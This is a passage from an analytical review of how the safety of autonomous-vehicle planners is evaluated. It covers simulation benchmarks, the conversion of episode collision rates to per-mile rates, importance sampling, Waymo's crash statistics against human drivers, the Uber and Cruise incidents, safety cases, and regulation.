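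The anchor provides little information about cyclists and pedestrians, because Cornelisse and colleagues took only the movements of Waymo's own cars from each recording. Those cars are automated, so software may have done some of the driving treated as human.

### A larger model of human behaviour

SPACeR, the earlier self-play system by Chang and colleagues, uses a large model of recorded traffic instead of the small anchor. The large model helps pedestrians and cyclists most. Wu and colleagues used Waymo's measure of realism to compare SPACeR with TerraZero, which uses no human examples.

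| | Realism, cars | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Cars that collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a simple reward | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| TerraZero | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |

TerraZero's detailed rewards and varied scenes made its cars as realistic as a model of human driving, with a sixth of the collisions, but did not do the same for pedestrians and cyclists. SHRED narrowed the gap for pedestrians, who scored 0.724 in its own tests, but its cyclists scored 0.672. Giving each type of road user its own movement and rewards had raised the cyclists' score by only 0.004.

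## From benchmark collision rates to assurance on real streets

Nearly all published collision rates for simulated planners are percentages of test episodes, whereas crash rates for cars in service are per mile. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often the dangerous situations in the test occur on real streets. Depending on that frequency, a planner that collides in 9 percent of episodes could be far more dangerous than a human driver or fairly safe.

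### From episodes to miles

Lian and colleagues reported a 9 percent collision rate in tests where every episode contained a threatening cyclist and a driver one metre behind. At that rate, a car that met one such scene every 1,000 miles on real streets would meet 1,000 of them in a million miles and crash 90 times. If it met one every 100,000 miles, it would crash 0.9 times over the same distance. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, report that human drivers in four American urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. The 9 percent rate is therefore consistent with a car that crashes 22 times as often as human drivers, or with one that crashes less often than they do, counting only its crashes in this kind of encounter.

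A full conversion adds up every kind of encounter a car meets:

$$R=\sum_j f_j\,c_j\,s_j$$

R is the number of crashes per million miles. For encounters of kind j, f_j is the number the car meets per million miles, c_j is the chance that one ends in a collision, and s_j is the chance that the collision is serious enough to count. A benchmark measures c_j for a few kinds of encounter that its designers picked for their difficulty.

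The frequency f_j depends partly on the planner. A car that slows early for a blind corner gets into fewer emergencies, but episodes that start with the emergency already under way don't measure this benefit. Drivers in the four urban areas had about 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists per million miles. The planner Lian and colleagues proposed hit the cyclist in 2 percent of episodes, so it could match those drivers only if the staged scene came up no more than once in 400,000 miles.

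The collision chance c_j depends on how the simulated people behave. The cyclist in that test pretends to yield in 30 percent of episodes. If all the cyclist collisions happened in those episodes, the planner hit the cyclist in about one in 15 of them. If real cyclists pretended to yield a tenth as often, the cyclist collision rate would then fall from 2 to 0.2 percent with the same planner.

Severity matters as much, because a simulator usually counts any contact, and most contacts on real streets are minor. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78 percent of the 736 automated-car crashes they studied were too slight for a reasonable person to report to the police.

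### Driving the miles instead

Testers can measure a rate per mile directly by driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles this would take. At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing nearly 100 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

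Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million the test requires. This doesn't complete the test, because those miles must be free of deaths and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result.

According to Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in the four areas they studied were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. With six expected, one or none would be clear evidence of an improvement, but two would fall just short. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software, driven in different cities.

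### Making rare dangers common

Most miles of driving contain nothing dangerous, so testers have looked for ways to skip them. In accelerated testing, simulated road users behave dangerously more often than real ones would, and the testers then give each crash less weight. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the natural probability of a scene x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over n tests is

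$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where I is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one driver in 10,000 pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, and the test makes every second driver do it. Each resulting crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 tests produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 4 crashes per million encounters. Seeing 20 crashes in natural traffic would take about 5 million encounters.

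An early version for motorway driving, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, produced 0.046 crashes per test. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those in simulated natural traffic, within the precision of the estimates. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) then used reinforcement learning to choose when the surrounding cars should make adversarial manoeuvres. It trained only on the dangerous moments and reported testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

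Researchers at the University of Michigan have since applied the method to whole urban trips. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a route with signalised junctions and roundabouts. The system had an estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, compared with 3 for human drivers in Michigan.

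The same researchers also ran the system through staged encounters, and comparing the two kinds of test shows that a collision rate per episode means little by itself. The system hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of runs and an oncoming car turning left across its path in 56 percent. It collided in 2.6 percent of runs when it made an unprotected left turn itself, and it hit nobody in 150 runs at a crosswalk. The estimate for whole trips, one crash every 332 miles, resembles none of these results.

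The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. Once, the car stopped in the junction on a green light because the part that predicted other vehicles' paths ignored traffic signals, so it expected a vehicle facing a red light to drive on. In roundabouts, where it had priority, the car didn't slow for drivers who were clearly going to push in, which caused several crashes.

The weights are accurate only if the model of natural behaviour is. If one driver in 1,000 really pulls out, every crash in the example should count ten times as much. If the model never lets a cyclist feign yielding, weighting cannot recover the crashes that feints would cause. The Michigan researchers checked their simulated human traffic against five years of crash records and found 2.93 crashes per million miles against 3.00. That is a good match, but it covers only crashes between people. The simulated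 people might still react differently from real people to an unusually hesitant automated car.

The estimate is also incomplete for junctions in two ways. The four crash types in the results for whole trips all describe collisions between vehicles, although the system performed worst with pedestrians in the staged tests. The car also received exact positions instead of sensor data, which probably makes the estimate too low.

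### The crash record of driverless taxis

The most careful independent comparison so far comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covered 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even a scraped bumper to the federal government, whereas human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each operator report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

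| Crashes per million miles | All, Waymo | All, human drivers | With injury, Waymo | With injury, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

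San Francisco's smaller gap may come from how people report crashes. More than half of the recorded crashes by human drivers there involved an injury, compared with less than a third in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco were never reported to the police. Streetsblog (2026) raises the same doubt. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, 77 percent lower in Los Angeles and 81 percent lower in Phoenix. The gap on this measure is similar in all three cities, although the counts are small.

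The result depends heavily on the reasonable-person question. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles is based on 64 crashes. The researchers were sure about only 25 of these and marked the other 39 "maybe". Waymo's rate would be 88 percent lower than the human rate if only the 25 were counted, and 83 percent higher if all 372 driverless crashes that Waymo reported on public roads were counted, though the 372 include every scrape and the human record leaves most scrapes out. Including the "maybe" cases was a sensible and fairly cautious choice.

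Waymo's own comparison now covers five times the distance. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction, 81 percent, with a stricter definition and a different benchmark. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that average drivers would have had.

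The smallest reduction is in rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 with a reported injury, compared with 169 expected from the benchmark. Those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of the rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle drove into the Waymo. Automation has evidently reduced the risk of being hit from behind less than it has reduced the other dangers at a junction.

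### Pedestrians, cyclists and the left turn

The evidence is more limited for the people planners most need to protect at junctions. A ratio below 1 in the table favours Waymo. The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and do not include any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Comparison | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human drivers (95% interval) |
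|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | Teoh and colleagues, all reportable | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | Teoh and colleagues, all reportable | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Side-on or at an angle | Teoh and colleagues, all reportable | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| With a pedestrian | Waymo, injury | 7 | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| With a cyclist | Waymo, injury | 9 | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | Waymo, injury | 15 | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) |

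For cyclists, the two comparisons seem to contradict each other, mostly because they use different crash rates for human drivers. Under Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would be expected to have 65 cyclist injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, or 0.24 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found about 0.05 police-reported cyclist crashes of any severity per million miles. Waymo raises its benchmark to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, including suburbs where there may be few cyclists.

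Weighting by location is right in principle, because a taxi in central San Francisco passes more bicycles than a commuter's car on the edge of Phoenix. But the weighting also accounts for most of the reported 86 percent reduction for cyclists. Against the unadjusted rate of 0.05, Waymo's nine crashes would give a ratio of about 0.65, with an interval that extends above 1. The pedestrian result is more robust, with a ratio of about 0.3 on the same comparison. Waymo is probably safer for cyclists than the average driver, but the 86 percent figure depends on an adjustment that Waymo chose. The finding for collisions between vehicles at junctions holds with or without the adjustment.

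Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the shares of different crash types instead of crash rates per mile. This allows the study to include operators that don't publish their mileage, though Waymo still accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the main analysis. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Left turns are therefore not a special weakness of driverless cars, relative to their other crashes.

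Jang used a language model to sort the reports by crash type, and its labels matched the coded data 74 percent of the time. The labels also tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model labeled only 7 of them that way. Human readers may be less influenced by the operator's account, but Teoh and colleagues also relied on operators' narratives when they judged who caused a crash.

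### Which human driver?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog says this sets the bar far too low. Waymo answers that an average driver is the right comparison for measuring the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either group, but add that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a car safe.

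By a rough calculation, if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 64 percent. It would disappear if their rate were below 18 percent of the average. Comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars makes little difference. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the latest models.

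Empty cars also complicate the comparison. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82 percent. Empty cars don't distort the figures for pedestrians and cyclists in this way. But if half of a taxi's miles are empty, cyclists are exposed to two miles of driving for each mile a passenger travels, which a rate per mile driven doesn't show.

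### What the record says about reinforcement learning

Waymo's safety data cover its service as a whole and don't include how its planner was trained. The company has said that it trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Waymo researchers, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of recorded driving and reported fewer failures in hard scenes than with imitation alone. Waymo hasn't published how much each method contributes to its current planner's behaviour, what the reward contains, or whether it sets limits like those in a constrained Markov decision process.

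The crash record therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning produced the 82 percent. Good sensors, detailed maps, cautious speeds and checks on the planner's output could all contribute, as could remote staff, from whom a Waymo car can request information in unusual situations. The record does show that a system trained partly with reinforcement learning can have a low crash rate. But none of the planners tested in CARLA or PufferDrive has a record on public streets, so we can't infer that they would have one too.

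To isolate the planner's contribution, an operator would have to run two planners in otherwise identical cars on the same streets. Waymo pools all its software releases in its public comparison, partly because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group.

### Three collisions with people

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors first registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. When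 it detected the danger, a built-in one-second delay kept it from braking immediately, and the human supervisor was looking at a phone.

A planner in a simulator with exact positions would have received her path from the start and might well have stopped. Its benchmark score would have been accurate for the planner but would not have reflected this failure.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Almost any scoring rule would assign the first impact to the human driver, and a benchmark that ends the episode at first contact, as BehaviorBench does, would not simulate what followed. The reward functions in this field also don't train a planner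 to respond when a person is under the car.

Cruise then failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA, which later imposed a consent order. Cruise had already ended driverless service, within weeks of the collision. Crash records based on operators' own reports are reliable only if the operators are candid.

In the third case, in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. By Waymo's account, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB opened an investigation.

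The car's approach speed deserves as much attention as its reaction, which may have been better than a person's. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop it in the same distance from just under 16 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, approaching about 1 mph more slowly would have avoided the collision. Comparing the car with a human driver only from the moment the child appears leaves out the choice of speed, and a careful driver passing parked cars outside a school might have been going slower than 17 mph.

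### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check, and it can cover driving behavior that has never caused a crash. An invented fragment for the left turn might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects cyclists in time at the junctions it uses | Detection rates by distance, light and weather | Runs of missed frames in low sun |
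| It enters only when it can clear the junction or stop safely | Simulated turns, track tests, records from service | Cyclists who ride faster than the check assumes |
| It stays still after hitting a person | Track tests with a dummy beside and under the car | A collision that the software takes for a minor one |
| A new release keeps these properties | The same tests on every release | More hard braking after the release |

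Someone reviewing the third row before October 2023 could have asked Cruise for the evidence. A crash rate would not have led them to ask for it, because the event had not yet happened.

Several standards guide this work. UL 4600 sets out how to assess the safety case for an automated vehicle as a whole. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't detect a dark coat at night. ISO 34502 describes how to organise tests around scenarios. Part I of the Michigan study criticises all three for covering the vehicle's own functions but not how its driving affects everyone around it. A car that brakes hard for a cyclist may meet its specification and still cause a rear-end collision.

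The criticism accurately describes many assessments, but a safety case can cover a driver following the car as easily as it covers a sensor. A more serious weakness of safety cases is that the developer usually writes them and chooses the evidence. Cruise had published an account of its safety work that covered intended functions, equipment failures, passengers and operations, and one of its cars still dragged a pedestrian. An outside assessor with access to the tests can reduce this problem, but the Michigan researchers note that companies disclose too little about their test procedures for outsiders to do so now.

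### What regulators require

The United States relies mostly on information that arrives after a crash. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which contain no driving test for the software. NHTSA has required operators to report crashes since 2021, and in June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one police use. It doesn't require them to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish it. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion. Some states add their own rules. California requires permits, and since 2014 it has required companies testing automated cars to report damage of any amount.

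Britain plans to assess self-driving cars before they enter service, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that hold authorised vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's figures wouldn't show whether a car meets that standard, because the comparison is with average drivers, including careless ones.

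The United Nations writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. Its first regulation for automated driving, from 2020, covers lane keeping on motorways and has little bearing on junctions. In January 2026 its working party approved the text of a much broader regulation, which would require manufacturers to argue in a safety case that their cars are safe before they go into use, to have their system for managing safety audited, and to monitor the cars afterwards.

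### After a software update

The case for relying on statistics is that a crash rate measures what people care about, whereas an argument can be persuasive and wrong. The Michigan researchers want an independent tester, who needs no knowledge of how the software works, to produce an unbiased estimate of that rate before any large deployment. Waymo instead uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and treats its crash data as a later check on whether that process works. Waymo (2026) reports the latest crash figures and refers readers to a separate paper for the release criteria.

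A crash record is of limited use after a software update, because the update may change how the cars drive. If an update doubled Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles on the new software to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. By then it would have had about 19 injury crashes instead of 9. If the update doubled only the rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, detecting the change would take about 360 million miles, more than the fleet has ever driven.

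A low crash rate to date is therefore weak evidence that the next release is safe for pedestrians, unless there is also evidence that the new software behaves like the old. Running the same simulated and track tests on both versions can provide some of that evidence. The tests would need to include the situations in which the change might matter, and a team that altered the planner to fix one fault may not know what else it altered. A planner retrained from scratch by reinforcement learning is harder to assure than one with a single rewritten rule, because every weight in its network may have changed.

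Operators can also limit the damage from a mistaken safety argument by releasing software gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and others, who regard gradual release as inevitable because any claim of extremely high reliability has a real chance of being wrong. They propose a statistical method that limits the risk at each stage of the expansion. Operators might first run a release on a few cars in one district, then across a whole city, with the permitted mileage growing as evidence accumulates. Pedestrians and cyclists in the first district still bear the early risk without being asked.

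Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument assumes the cars are already safer. For a new planner, the safety case has to support that assumption, and data from the first few million miles can refute it only if the planner is much less safe than human drivers.
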